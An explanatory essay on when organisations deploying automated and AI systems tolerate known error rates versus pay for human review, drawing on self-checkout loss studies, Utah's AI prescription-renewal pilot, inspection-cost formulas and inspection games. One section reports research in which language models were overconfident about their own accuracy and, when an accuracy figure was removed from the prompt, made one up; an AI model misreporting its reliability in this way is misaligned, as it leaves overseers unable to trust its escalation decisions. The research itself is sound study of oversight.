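# When deployers of AI accept known error rates instead of paying for human oversight

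## What does it mean to accept a known failure rate?

An organisation that hands a task to an automated system also takes on the system's mistakes. It can pay people to look for and correct them, or it can let some through and accept the consequences. Shops, banks and factories have long faced this choice, and companies and public bodies now face it when they use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, sort applications or renew prescriptions. Supermarket self-checkout is a useful first example because the errors are easy to picture and retailers have spent years trying to count them.

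Shoppers at self-checkout machines sometimes fail to scan an item, perhaps because the barcode is hard to find, they are in a hurry, or they don't intend to pay. Matt Hopkins, a criminologist who led a 2026 University of Leicester study of 39 retailers, found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost to the shop of €2.50 each. If each of those transactions has one missed item, the shop loses an average of 2.5 to 12 cents per transaction across all transactions. A cashier at every machine would stop much of that loss, but the shop would again have to pay the wages that the machines were meant to save. So shops usually assign one employee to a whole bank of machines and accept the losses that person doesn't prevent. Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, surveyed 93 retailers and judged that few of those using the machines could realistically imagine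 a future without them, even though about two-thirds of respondents thought the losses were getting worse.

### The basic terms

The retailer in this example is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an automated system and decides how closely to watch it ("operator" means the same). In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, a deployer uses a system under its own authority, while a provider develops the system and puts it on the market. The two can have quite different ideas of how well the system works, because the provider usually knows how it did in testing and the deployer finds out how it does in everyday use.

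The *failure rate*, p, is the share of cases the system gets wrong. At the checkout, a case is one transaction, and the system must include the shopper because the machine cannot scan anything by itself. The *loss per failure*, L, is the average harm from one uncaught error, counting everyone it affects. The *cost per check*, c, is what the deployer pays to have a person examine one case, and the *catch rate*, d, is the share of errors that such a check finds and corrects.

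Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss per case, which is the simplest version of what regulators mean by risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, includes the same two elements. The average can mislead, because a deployer that combines different kinds of error will have a poor idea of which ones account for its losses. A missed scan costs the shop €2.50, but a "walkaway", where the customer leaves without paying for anything, costs €88 on the Leicester figures.

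The failure rate p also depends on more than the machine. ECR Retail Loss's *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), from an industry group that commissions research for retailers, draws on earlier work in which the perceived chance of getting caught matters a good deal to would-be thieves. A shop that removes staff from the checkout may therefore raise the failure rate it had planned to tolerate. The size of the increase depends on how many of the missed scans are theft, which nobody seems to know. Retailers in the Leicester study attributed between 6% and 80% of their losses to theft. Colin Peacock of ECR Retail Loss, quoted in The Grocer in June 2026, attributes most of the loss to ordinary people making everyday mistakes.

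### Accepted, unmeasured and hidden errors

A customer cannot tell why a deployer leaves errors alone. The deployer may know its failure rate and have decided to accept it, it may not know the rate, or it may know the rate and keep it from the people affected.

A deployer accepts a failure rate, in the proper sense, when it knows the rate and has compared it with the cost of lowering it. NIST calls the attitude behind this risk tolerance, an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives, and leaves the right level open. McKenzie argues similarly about credit card fraud in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*. Past some point, the next measure against fraud costs a business more, in staff or in honest customers turned away, than the fraud it would stop. Some retailers treat walkaways, where customers leave the self-checkout without paying, in roughly the same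 way. ECR Retail Loss' *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, published in November 2025, surveyed 18 retailers. A few of them track the loss and typically put it at 0.3% to 0.7% of self-checkout sales.

Several others in the same survey admitted that they had no reliable data, which is much more common than talk of "accepted" losses suggests. Part of the reason is how shops count. Retailers calculate *shrink*, the stock they lose to theft, error or damage, by subtracting what they find on the shelves from what their purchase and sales records imply should be there. Many do this once a year. The count gives a total but no causes, so a retailer can know the exact value of its missing stock and still have little idea how much of it went through the self-checkout. Only about a third of Beck's respondents had done any research to validate their estimate of the self-checkout share. One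 manager who spoke to the ECR researchers in 2018 described the cost as "one of those numbers that the Operations Team could dismiss or refute".

A deployer that has not measured its error rate is guessing. The rate may turn out to be tiny. According to NIST's guidance, being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. But the deployer cannot have weighed the errors against the cost of catching them, because it knows only the cost.

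Measuring a failure rate badly falls somewhere between knowing it and not knowing it. Some shops let customers scan their own items with a handheld scanner, and staff then rescan a few items from selected baskets. In the 2018 ECR data, these partial checks found an error 2.88% of the time. When one retailer had staff rescan every item in 20,000 randomly chosen baskets, they found errors in 43.4%. The comparison is rough because the baskets were different, but a manager who saw only the first figure would have sincerely believed that the failure rate was far lower than it was.

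Clear examples of concealment are harder to find, since a hidden error rate leaves little public trace. The nearest example in the ECR interviews is a loss-prevention manager's complaint that colleagues on the development side "won't believe data which might show that losses have gone up", which is more like motivated disbelief than secrecy. Outsiders routinely see only the figures a company chooses to publish. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah under a state programme that relaxes certain rules for testing, has said that its results show 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), data that the company gave the state and journalists later obtained show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September. Both statements can be true, and the difference between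 them is not evidence that anyone hid an error rate. But agreement with a doctor does not establish that the AI was right, and a patient who saw only Doctronic's statement would not know how often the AI completed a request.

When a deployer discloses its error rate, customers can go elsewhere and an insurer can set a price. Concealing the rate leaves everyone else acting on false beliefs about the risk, even though the deployer's own calculations may be correct.

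### What different kinds of oversight buy

*Human oversight* means people reviewing, sampling, correcting or stopping an automated system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, and all three have to work. A checkout supervisor who spots an unpaid basket but cannot leave the machine she is unjamming has only monitored.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human oversight by whether the system can produce its output without the person. The person is a gate if it cannot, and a switch if the system runs by default but the person can step in. Suppose one system requires a manager to press a button before a payment goes out, and another gives the manager thirty seconds to cancel a payment before it goes out automatically. The screens might look much alike, but if the manager is at lunch, only the second system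 will send the payment.

The Utah pilot is designed to move through several of these arrangements in turn. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Then the system works on its own, and doctors check a random sample of its output. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an acne-prescribing service in the same state also has three stages of physician review.

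The gate requires approval before each action. It lets the deployer stop an error before it does any harm, but the deployer pays the full cost per check on every case, including the great majority that were fine. It can also help officials defend a deployment against criticism. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Officials refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gave the reason that a licensed physician still reviewed every refill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of control as the strongest and slowest, but says it decays into rubber-stamping when volume rises. In the terms above, d falls while c stays the same, because reviewers under pressure stop reading.

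Some deployers avoid paying c by getting the customer to do the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, often ask their users to approve actions, which makes the user an overseer as well. Similarly, when a self-checkout screen prompts shoppers to check or rescan an item, they correct themselves more than 80% of the time, and the shop pays no wages for it.

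*Escalation* means that the system passes a case to a person, usually because its confidence is low. Doctronic's AI must do this when a request falls outside its guidelines or contains conflicting information. Escalation appeals to deployers because people spend time only on the doubtful cases. But an AI that is wrong with high confidence doesn't escalate the case. Similarly, many self-checkouts call the supervisor when the weight in the bagging area doesn't match the scanned goods, but not when a shopper drops an unscanned item straight into a bag beside that area.

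Random sampling does little for individual cases, because nobody checks most of them. It lets the deployer estimate p, provided the sample is random and the check is thorough. Retailers often let an algorithm pick which customers to audit, which should find more errors per audit but makes the sample a poor estimate of the overall rate. The Utah regulators also want to know about severity, and Doctronic has made an early attempt to estimate L as well as p. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, in the first months the company graded every reported disagreement between its AI and a clinician, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

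Checking after the event is cheaper to organise because reviewers can work through a batch when it suits them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that such periodic review will become more common as AI systems take on more, because it scales. Baum and Laux note that it mostly corrects the system's future behaviour, since the decision has already taken effect. How much that matters depends on the harm. A doctor who looks at a 90-day prescription the next morning can still prevent most of the damage, but a shop that waits until then to review its video has already lost the goods.

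Waiting for complaints is cheaper still. Patients and pharmacists in Utah can ask for a human review at any time. The deployer pays for a review only when somebody objects, so it hears only about errors that the person affected notices and has a reason to report. A shopper who was overcharged by the machine may come back with the receipt, but a shopper who wasn't charged for a bottle of wine has little reason to.

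The self-checkout supervisor is the classic case of one person watching many machines. In ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (2022), a survey of more than 6,000 such staff, 59% usually worked alone and 38% looked after seven or more machines. Nearly two-thirds said they could not cope with their allocation, or could cope only when the shop was quiet. This arrangement spreads one wage over many transactions, but each transaction gets less attention.

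Deployers can also set limits in advance, which Baum and Laux count as a form of oversight as long as people keep revising the limits based on experience. For example, Doctronic's AI may not handle controlled drugs or start a new prescription. Such limits mainly reduce L, because they remove the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm. They don't make the remaining decisions more accurate.

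### "Rational" in a narrow sense

Here, a deployer's choice is *rational* if it has the lowest expected cost to the deployer. That cost includes the wages of the people who check and whatever part of the harm comes back to the deployer as lost stock, refunds, fines or departing customers. It need not include anything else. Calling a choice rational is not praise, and it does not imply that anyone calculated the costs. A retailer that rolled out machines without thinking about losses may have chosen the cheaper option by luck. Expected cost is an average, so the option with the lowest expected cost can still be a gamble that would ruin a small firm the one time it went wrong.

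The fraction of L that the deployer bears is the *deployer's share of the harm*, s, which runs from 0 to 1. For a missed scan, s is close to 1 because the shop has lost the goods. The opposite error occurs when a shopper accidentally scans an item twice and pays for both scans. The 2018 ECR report lists this among the failures of self-checkout and notes that the retailer profits from it, though it causes some confusion in the stock records. A retailer looking only at its own accounts therefore has good reason to invest in cameras that catch missed scans, but hardly any reason to look for double scans.

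An *externality* is economists' term for a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. A few euros on a grocery bill is a mild example, but a wrongly refused benefit claim can cost the applicant a great deal and the agency almost nothing. Rules can shift some of the cost back to the party that made the decision. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and other parties, for instance, forbids the acne-prescribing company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service.

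Two questions remain, and they are easy to conflate. When is it cheaper to tolerate errors than to check for them, and for whom is it cheaper? The first is largely arithmetic and depends on the *break-even failure rate*, above which checking a case costs less than the loss it prevents. The second matters because, other things being equal, a deployer that pays for a tenth of the harm can tolerate ten times the failure rate of one that pays for all of it, and be just as rational by its own accounts.

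## When is a human check worth its price?

Suppose a company uses an AI system to decide refund claims. A wrong decision costs the company $100 on average, and a person can examine one decision for $2. If nobody checks, errors cost an average of pL per case, the failure rate times the loss per failure. If someone checks every case, the company pays c each time and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, which come to p(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

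c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

pdL > c.

A check is worth its price, c, when the average loss it prevents, pdL, is greater than c. Here p is the failure rate, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an error. The break-even failure rate is therefore c/(dL). If c is 2 and L is 100, this rate is 2% for a reviewer who catches every error and 2.5% for one who catches 80% of them.

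Over 10,000 claims, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors costs $20,000. If the system gets 1% of the claims wrong, the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors and saves only $8,000. If it gets 4% wrong, the reviewer catches 320 of 400 and saves $32,000. The break-even error rate is higher for a worse reviewer. It rises to 5% if the reviewer catches 40% of errors, and if the reviewer catches less than 2%, a $2 check loses money even when the system gets every claim wrong.

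All this depends on having a decent figure for L. Strictly, L should be the difference between what an uncaught error costs and what it costs to fix a caught one. If putting a wrong decision right takes $10 of staff time, a catch saves only $90, and the break-even rate with the 80% reviewer rises to about 2.8%. Many losses also never appear on an invoice. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog about manufacturing, the main cost of letting a defective part through is the damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to turn into a number. A company that puts L at $100 when it is really $500 will tolerate five times the failure rate it should. (The company in this example bears the whole loss itself.)

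### False alarms

Reviewers sometimes object to decisions that were right. Let f be the share of correct decisions that a reviewer wrongly flags, and F the cost of each false alarm. A check then costs c plus (1 − p)fF on average, and the break-even failure rate becomes

(c + fF) / (dL + fF).

If the reviewer who catches 80% of errors also flags 5% of correct decisions, and each false alarm costs $20 in delay and rework, fF is $1. The break-even rate then rises from 2.5% to 3/81, or 3.7%. A small f has such a large effect because most decisions are correct. At a failure rate of 2.5%, 10,000 claims contain 250 errors. The reviewer catches 200 of them but also flags nearly 490 correct decisions.

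Some false alarms not only waste time but also lead the reviewer to replace a correct decision with a bad one. If every false alarm does this, F is the full $100 and the break-even rate is 8.2%. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will usually raise both d and f, so it can make checking less worthwhile even as it catches more errors.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Manufacturers faced the same choice long before AI, whenever a delivery of parts arrived. In *Out of the Crisis*, W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, explained that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none, rather than a sample.

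SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on statistical quality control, explains the conditions for a single kind of part that goes into a larger product. The manufacturer tests every finished product, a defective part always makes the product fail, a good part always lets it pass, and replacement parts are available. The break-even rate is then the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective part, which is c/(dL) with d equal to 1.

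In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every integrated circuit that went into its televisions. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The company was spending 30 cents to avoid an average loss of less than half a cent, and with 60 circuits in each television, it wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, a department store found errors in one transaction in 1,000. An inspection cost $0.25 and each error cost $500 to correct later, so inspection broke even at an error rate of 0.05%. The store's error rate was twice that, so inspecting every transaction saved money.

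Deming's manufacturer has an advantage over most users of AI because it eventually discovers every defect, at the final test. A company that automates refund decisions may never hear about some of the wrong ones, which makes both p and L harder to estimate.

Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, consider a batch of items with a known defect rate p and an inspector who misses nothing. Each inspection changes the expected total cost by the same amount, c − pL, where c is the cost of an inspection and L is the loss from a missed defect. If that amount is negative, the company should inspect the whole batch, because stopping halfway would give up half the saving. If it is positive, the company should inspect nothing, since even the first inspection would cost more than it saves.

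The argument still holds if reviewers make mistakes, as long as those mistakes are independent from one case to the next, and if the items vary in more ways than good or bad. But the items must be independent and identically distributed, which means that they all have the same odds of being wrong and that the result of one check reveals nothing about the next case. The total cost must also be the sum of the costs of each item.

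The cost condition fails when a reviewer is salaried. The first check of the day costs a day's wages and the next hundred cost nothing extra, so a company may do best by checking as many cases as one person can handle. The condition also fails when reviewers get tired, because the hundredth check is then worse value than the tenth. Independence fails whenever the company is unsure of p, because each result then changes its estimate for all the remaining cases.

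Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a mathematical model of a single worker, who can do a task by hand, leave it to an AI system, or use the system and check its output. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of the work that goes to the AI, so the best share is all or nothing. Two workers with almost the same skill at spotting AI errors can therefore work in quite different ways. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster than the share delegated, the payoff is no longer linear, and some workers delegate only part of their work.

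The model also implies that workers may skip checks their company would pay for, because they weigh their own effort against their own loss from a mistake, which may be much smaller than the company's. Buying a better AI system can make this worse by making unchecked delegation more attractive, including to people who are poor at checking and did better work by hand.

### What a sample is for

A deployer that knows p can apply the all-or-none rule directly. Most deployers are less sure, and p can change when a provider updates its model or customers start sending different requests. Each check then improves the deployer's estimate of p as well as possibly catching an error. Under Chernoff and Ray's plan for unknown p, a company inspects items one at a time and uses the running count of defects to decide when to stop. If it has found few defects by a certain point, it sends out the rest of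 the batch; otherwise it keeps inspecting, possibly to the end.

Suppose the refund company has a new model and 10,000 claims to decide. It thinks the model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.5% or 6%. The average, 3.25%, is above the 2.5% break-even rate for the reviewer who catches 80% of errors. Without more information, the company should check every claim, at an expected total cost of $26,500, including the errors the reviewer misses. If it could find out the model's failure rate first, it would check no claims at 0.5% and all of them at 6%, and its expected cost would fall to $18,500.

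So the information is worth up to $8,000. Reviewing a random sample of 200 claims costs $400. The reviewer would find about one error on average if the model were good and nearly ten if it were bad. If the company judged the model bad whenever the reviewer found four or more errors, it would misjudge a good or bad model less than 2% of the time.

Baudin calculates how little it helps to inspect a sample when a supplier has delivered a million parts with only three defects. With no inspection, the next delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. Inspecting 260 of them raises the chance to 99.7%. Baudin would treat a single defect from such a supplier as strong evidence that something had changed, and would inspect every part until performance recovered. That seems a little quick, since the old defect rate would produce a bad delivery about once in 250. But a short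 period of full inspection once a year is not expensive.

Even under Deming's "no inspection", the manufacturer must inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable, according to SPC for Excel. Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology in manufacturing, notes that Deming's criterion assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which plot the defect rate over time to show when it has drifted. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually let factories stop inspecting every item, but in several of the factory examples Papadakis analysed, full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. A company that budgets for human review only until its AI system matures is similarly assuming that the system will improve enough to make that review unnecessary.

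### Escalating the doubtful cases

The calculations so far give every case the same chance of being wrong. If the system can identify doubtful cases, checking only those can cost less than checking everything or nothing. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 refund claims are routine, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and the other 1,000 are unusual, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall rate is 2.45%. With a perfect reviewer, checking nothing costs $24,500, checking everything costs $20,000, and checking only the unusual claims costs $6,500.

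DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where a system should draw the line. Let q be its probability of being right in a particular case. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and escalating costs c for certain. Escalation is cheaper when c < (1 − q)L, so the system should escalate whenever q is below

1 − c/L, that is, 1 minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error.

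With a $2 review and a $100 error, the threshold is 98%, which is the 2% break-even rate applied to a single case. A decision that is 97% likely to be right is therefore still worth sending to a person. The 98% threshold assumes that the person always gets the answer right. With the 80% reviewer, it would be 97.5%.

The threshold only works if the system's estimate of q is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction adds to the expected cost. With a threshold of 98%, a system that overestimates its chance of being right by five percentage points will act on cases where the true chance is 93%. In those cases, the company takes on an expected loss of $7 to save $2.

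They then tested eight language models on records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. After each prediction, the model either acted on it or escalated to a human. In most runs, the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, to separate the model's tendency to escalate from its estimate of its own accuracy. They looked for the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

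That point was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, meaning that, on the researchers' fitted line, these models would escalate most cases even if they were always right. Neither size nor architecture predicted the result. The prompts in this part of the experiment did not mention costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could see its review bill multiply, or its reviews nearly disappear, without changing its instructions. Newer models may behave differently, but their thresholds would also be unknown until somebody tested them.

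When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own judgement. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. An average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment.

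The researchers tested whether better instructions would fix this by telling two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. At that ratio, a model should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A small Qwen model made the cheaper choice 62% of the time without this information and 64% with it. When it could also reason at length before answering, it reached 79%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 87% with both the cost information and longer reasoning.

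Fine-tuning, which means further training on worked examples, got the Qwen model to choose correctly almost 100% of the time. This held even for the film task, which was not in its training examples, and for an error that cost 50 times as much as a review, the ratio in the refund example. However, the model relied on an accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning easily taught the model the arithmetic of escalation but not how to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which a deployer would have to measure separately.

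When a system carries out several steps, checking the finished case can be worth the price even if checking a single step is not. Suppose a case has six steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and any mistake costs $100. A $2 check on one step prevents at most $1 of expected loss. The finished case has a 5.9% chance of containing a mistake, so a $2 check at the end could save nearly three times its cost.

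Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, examined more than 250,000 purchasing cases from a multinational company. They applied a rule that would send a step to a person if similar situations were rare in the records, the usual next action was unclear, or a lot of money was involved. At one setting, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could be completed without one. At a stricter setting, the shares were 53.3% and 7.1%. A company told that a system can automate most steps should therefore ask how many cases will still need staff.

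Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated a simple agent that always chose the most common next action. Loosening the rule reduced average human interventions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases in which the agent, at every step, either escalated or matched the historical action also fell, from 55.6% to 45.2%. Some mismatches may have been harmless, since the historical action was not necessarily the only good one.

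### When people exploit the gaps

Some errors come from people who benefit from them. A shopper may notice that nobody rescans baskets on weekday mornings, and a fraudster may learn which refund claims a system approves without review. The failure rate p then depends on how much the deployer checks, so the deployer cannot measure it once and keep using that value in the formula. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and much of the early work on it, in the 1960s, concerned arms control.

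In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) uses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport as an example. Passengers are on their honour to buy a ticket, and inspectors check some of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fare is $3, the fine is $60 and checking one passenger costs $2. A passenger who cares only about money is indifferent between paying and cheating when the chance of inspection is one in 20, because the expected fine then equals the fare. The transport company is indifferent between checking and not checking when one passenger in 30 is cheating, because the expected fine then equals the cost of the check.

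At those rates neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, which game theorists call an equilibrium. If fewer passengers cheated, inspections would lose money and the company would cut them back. Cheating would then be profitable and more people would do it, so some cheating persists even though both sides have reasoned correctly. In general, the equilibrium cheating rate is the cost of an inspection divided by what the inspector recovers from a cheat. If a check costs $2 and catching a cheat recovers $100, the rate is 2%, the same as the break-even failure rate for a perfect reviewer.

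Banning thieves from a shop hurts them but brings the shop no money. In the model, such a penalty doesn't change the equilibrium cheating rate, but it lets the shop check less often.

Real behaviour matches the model only loosely. Avenhaus reports that the actual inspection rate in Munich was close to the one the model recommends. The model also implies that fines should just cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

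Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, studied a workplace version in the lab. Employees could work or shirk, and employers could pay to inspect them and withhold the wages of anyone they caught shirking. With the experiment's payoffs, the one-round equilibrium was for employers to inspect 75% of the time and employees to shirk 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. When employers could also pay bonuses, whether or not they had inspected, shirking fell to 15%. Rewards, as well as checks, can evidently keep the error rate down when people are causing the errors.

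An inspector does better if it can credibly commit to how it will inspect. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, the inspector announces in advance how sensitive its tests will be. It sets the sensitivity at the level where violations stop being profitable, accepting the extra false alarms, and the inspected state then complies. A shop could try something similar by committing to rescan a fixed share of baskets.

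A manager is tempted to break the commitment later, on finding that the rescans catch hardly anything and cost more than they recover. But the failure rate is low because of the rescans, so it doesn't reliably predict what would happen without them. This doesn't apply to honest mistakes, because shoppers who make them aren't weighing the odds of being caught.

### Where the average misleads

Even when nobody is trying to exploit them, two systems with the same expected loss can need quite different oversight. Suppose each handles 10,000 refund claims a day and every error costs $100. System A has an independent 1% chance of getting each claim wrong. System B is normally flawless, but on one day in 100, at random, a fault makes it get every claim wrong. Both have a long-run failure rate of 1%, which is below the break-even rate, so by the formula neither is worth checking.

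Now suppose the 80% reviewer examines three claims each morning, before any decision takes effect, and the company can stop the system if one of them is wrong.

| | System A: scattered errors | System B: errors all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day without checks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss on most days | $8,000 to $12,000 | $0 |
| Loss on a one-in-100 bad day | About $12,300 | $1,000,000 |
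| Daily cost of three checks | $6 | $6 |
| Expected daily loss prevented | $2.40 | About $9,900 |

For System A, the figure in the last row comes from correcting the occasional error in the sample. For System B, the three checks will almost certainly reveal a bad day in time to prevent any harm, if the reviewer's misses are independent. The company must subtract the cost of handling that day's claims some other way, but the checks are still worth far more than they cost. This follows from expected costs alone, even if the company has no dislike of risk, once it counts what one error reveals about the others.

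A second AI model may not catch the first one's errors, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

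Choosing better models may not make one a more reliable check on another. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, and so do models from the same developer. Suppose a second model is wrong in 5% of all cases but in half of the cases the first model gets wrong. It will catch at most half of the first model's errors, although its overall accuracy might lead a deployer to expect 95%.

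An average can also mislead when losses are rare but very large. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million error has an expected cost of $1 per case, the same as System A's. A company that handles 10,000 cases a year would see such an error about once a century, so its accounts will probably show no such loss. If the error does happen, it may bankrupt the company.

Insurers have to hold capital against this kind of variation. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains, more variable losses require much larger capital buffers even when the expected loss is the same. If one loss can dwarf all the others, taking on more customers adds to the risk instead of spreading it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a related worry about errors that occur together. An insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but it cannot easily price a failure at an AI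 provider that hits many customers at once. An uninsured deployer faces the same variation with fewer resources.

Sometimes the deployer can identify which cases could cause large losses. If only one case in 1,000 could lead to the $1 million error, and one in 1,000 of those cases fails, the expected loss is $1,000 for each of them. Checking every case at $2 each would still cost more than it saved, but checking only the dangerous ones would be well worth the money.

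When harm is irreversible, as with a serious reaction to the wrong medicine, a review after the event comes too late to prevent it, so its catch rate is zero however careful the reviewer is. It is also a bad idea to estimate the error rate p by letting such errors happen, which is a reason to review every case at first and fewer as evidence accumulates.

Deployers can need a lot of evidence to justify relaxing human review. If n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, and the reviewers would have caught any, the deployer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the refund company, 150 clean cases would be enough to show that the rate is probably below 2%. In the Utah prescription pilot, doctors review 250 requests in advance for each group of medicines, and a perfect record on those would only show that the failure rate was probably below 1.2%. If an error could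 do $1 million of harm, the break-even rate for a $2 check would be two in a million, and the deployer would need 1.5 million clean cases to show that its failure rate was probably below that. Few deployers will ever review that many, so for the worst errors they will have to choose a level of oversight without knowing whether their failure rate is above or below the break-even rate.

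## What do self-checkout losses show?

A supermarket is in a much better position to find its break-even rate. Each missed scan costs it a few euros, and a large chain has enough of them to estimate its failure rate within weeks if it watches closely. For years, few chains did. In *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss*, Beck (2011) looked at retailers' case studies and a survey of employees, and concluded from the data then available that self-checkout seemed to have little effect on shrink. Better data have since changed that conclusion, though they are still messy.

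### The 2018 estimate

For its 2018 study, ECR Retail Loss collected data from 13 retailers with a combined turnover of €586 billion. Most of its findings on fixed machines, where customers scan their goods at a till, came from comparing stores and from video.

At three grocery chains, shrink (lost stock) was between 33% and 147% higher in stores with self-checkout than in stores without it. The 147% figure came from 32 stores whose machines didn't weigh the bagged goods. The same chain had 740 stores with weight checks, and their losses were 52% higher than in its stores without self-checkout. At a fourth retailer, which didn't sell groceries, the gap was 8%. Its stores had at most four machines each, and a supervisor watched them closely. The researchers couldn't establish that the stores were otherwise alike, so the smaller gaps may not be due to the scales or the supervisor. For example,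 a chain might put self-checkout in its busiest city stores first, and those would probably lose more stock anyway.

Losses also rose with use, according to data from two retailers with just over 2,000 stores. Shrink was 13 to 21 basis points higher where about half to 60% of transactions went through self-checkout than where about 30% did. That is somewhat less than one basis point for each additional percentage point of transactions.

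The video evidence is more direct. One company used software and human observers to spot items that passed the till without registering, and another had people watch every self-checkout transaction in 20 stores for a week. Unscanned goods came to 0.44% of self-checkout sales. Both companies had switched off their weight checks, which probably raised the figure. But the figure excludes walkaways and produce weighed as a different item, such as grapes as carrots, so the full loss could be higher.

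From all this, ECR Retail Loss drew the rule of thumb that each 1% of sales going through fixed machines adds about one basis point to a store's shrink, so the store loses about 1% of what it sells through them. That rate is more than double the loss rate in the videos. The researchers said they based the rule partly on interviews and their own experience.

By this rule, a store with half its sales going through self-checkout loses an extra 0.5% of its total sales. That was a 75% increase in the 2018 study, which put average grocery shrink at 0.67% of sales. ECR Retail Loss started from shrink of 1.5% in its 2022 survey of checkout staff, so it reported the same extra loss as an increase of about 30%. Percentage increases are hard to compare between studies, so a retailer deciding whether to keep its machines needs the loss as a share of sales.

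In the 2018 data, partial audits found errors in 2.88% of baskets, while full audits found them in 43.4%. These figures come from handheld scanners, so they are weak evidence about fixed machines, but they do show how a check can fail. If a shopper has missed one item out of 50 and an employee rescans five at random, the employee has a one-in-ten chance of finding the mistake. Taken at face value, the audit figures imply that partial audits caught even fewer, about one in every 15 faulty baskets. Partial audits put the net loss at 0.31% of handheld sales and full audits put it at 4.68%, which is easily enough to make a profitable system unprofitable.

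Larger baskets were more likely to contain an error. Full audits found at least one error in 25.6% of baskets with fewer than 15 items and in 67.7% of those with 57 or more. The researchers estimated a 60% chance of an error in a 50-item basket, which implies that shoppers got each item right about 98% of the time.

### What the 2026 study adds

The University of Leicester study led by Matt Hopkins covers three times as many retailers. In their stores with self-checkout, the machines handled 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, according to Neerman (2026) in *Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*. People with full trolleys still tend to use a cashier, so the average self-checkout basket is worth about 60% of the average staffed one. A retailer that applied the 2018 rule to its share of transactions instead of its share of sales would overestimate its losses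 by about a third.

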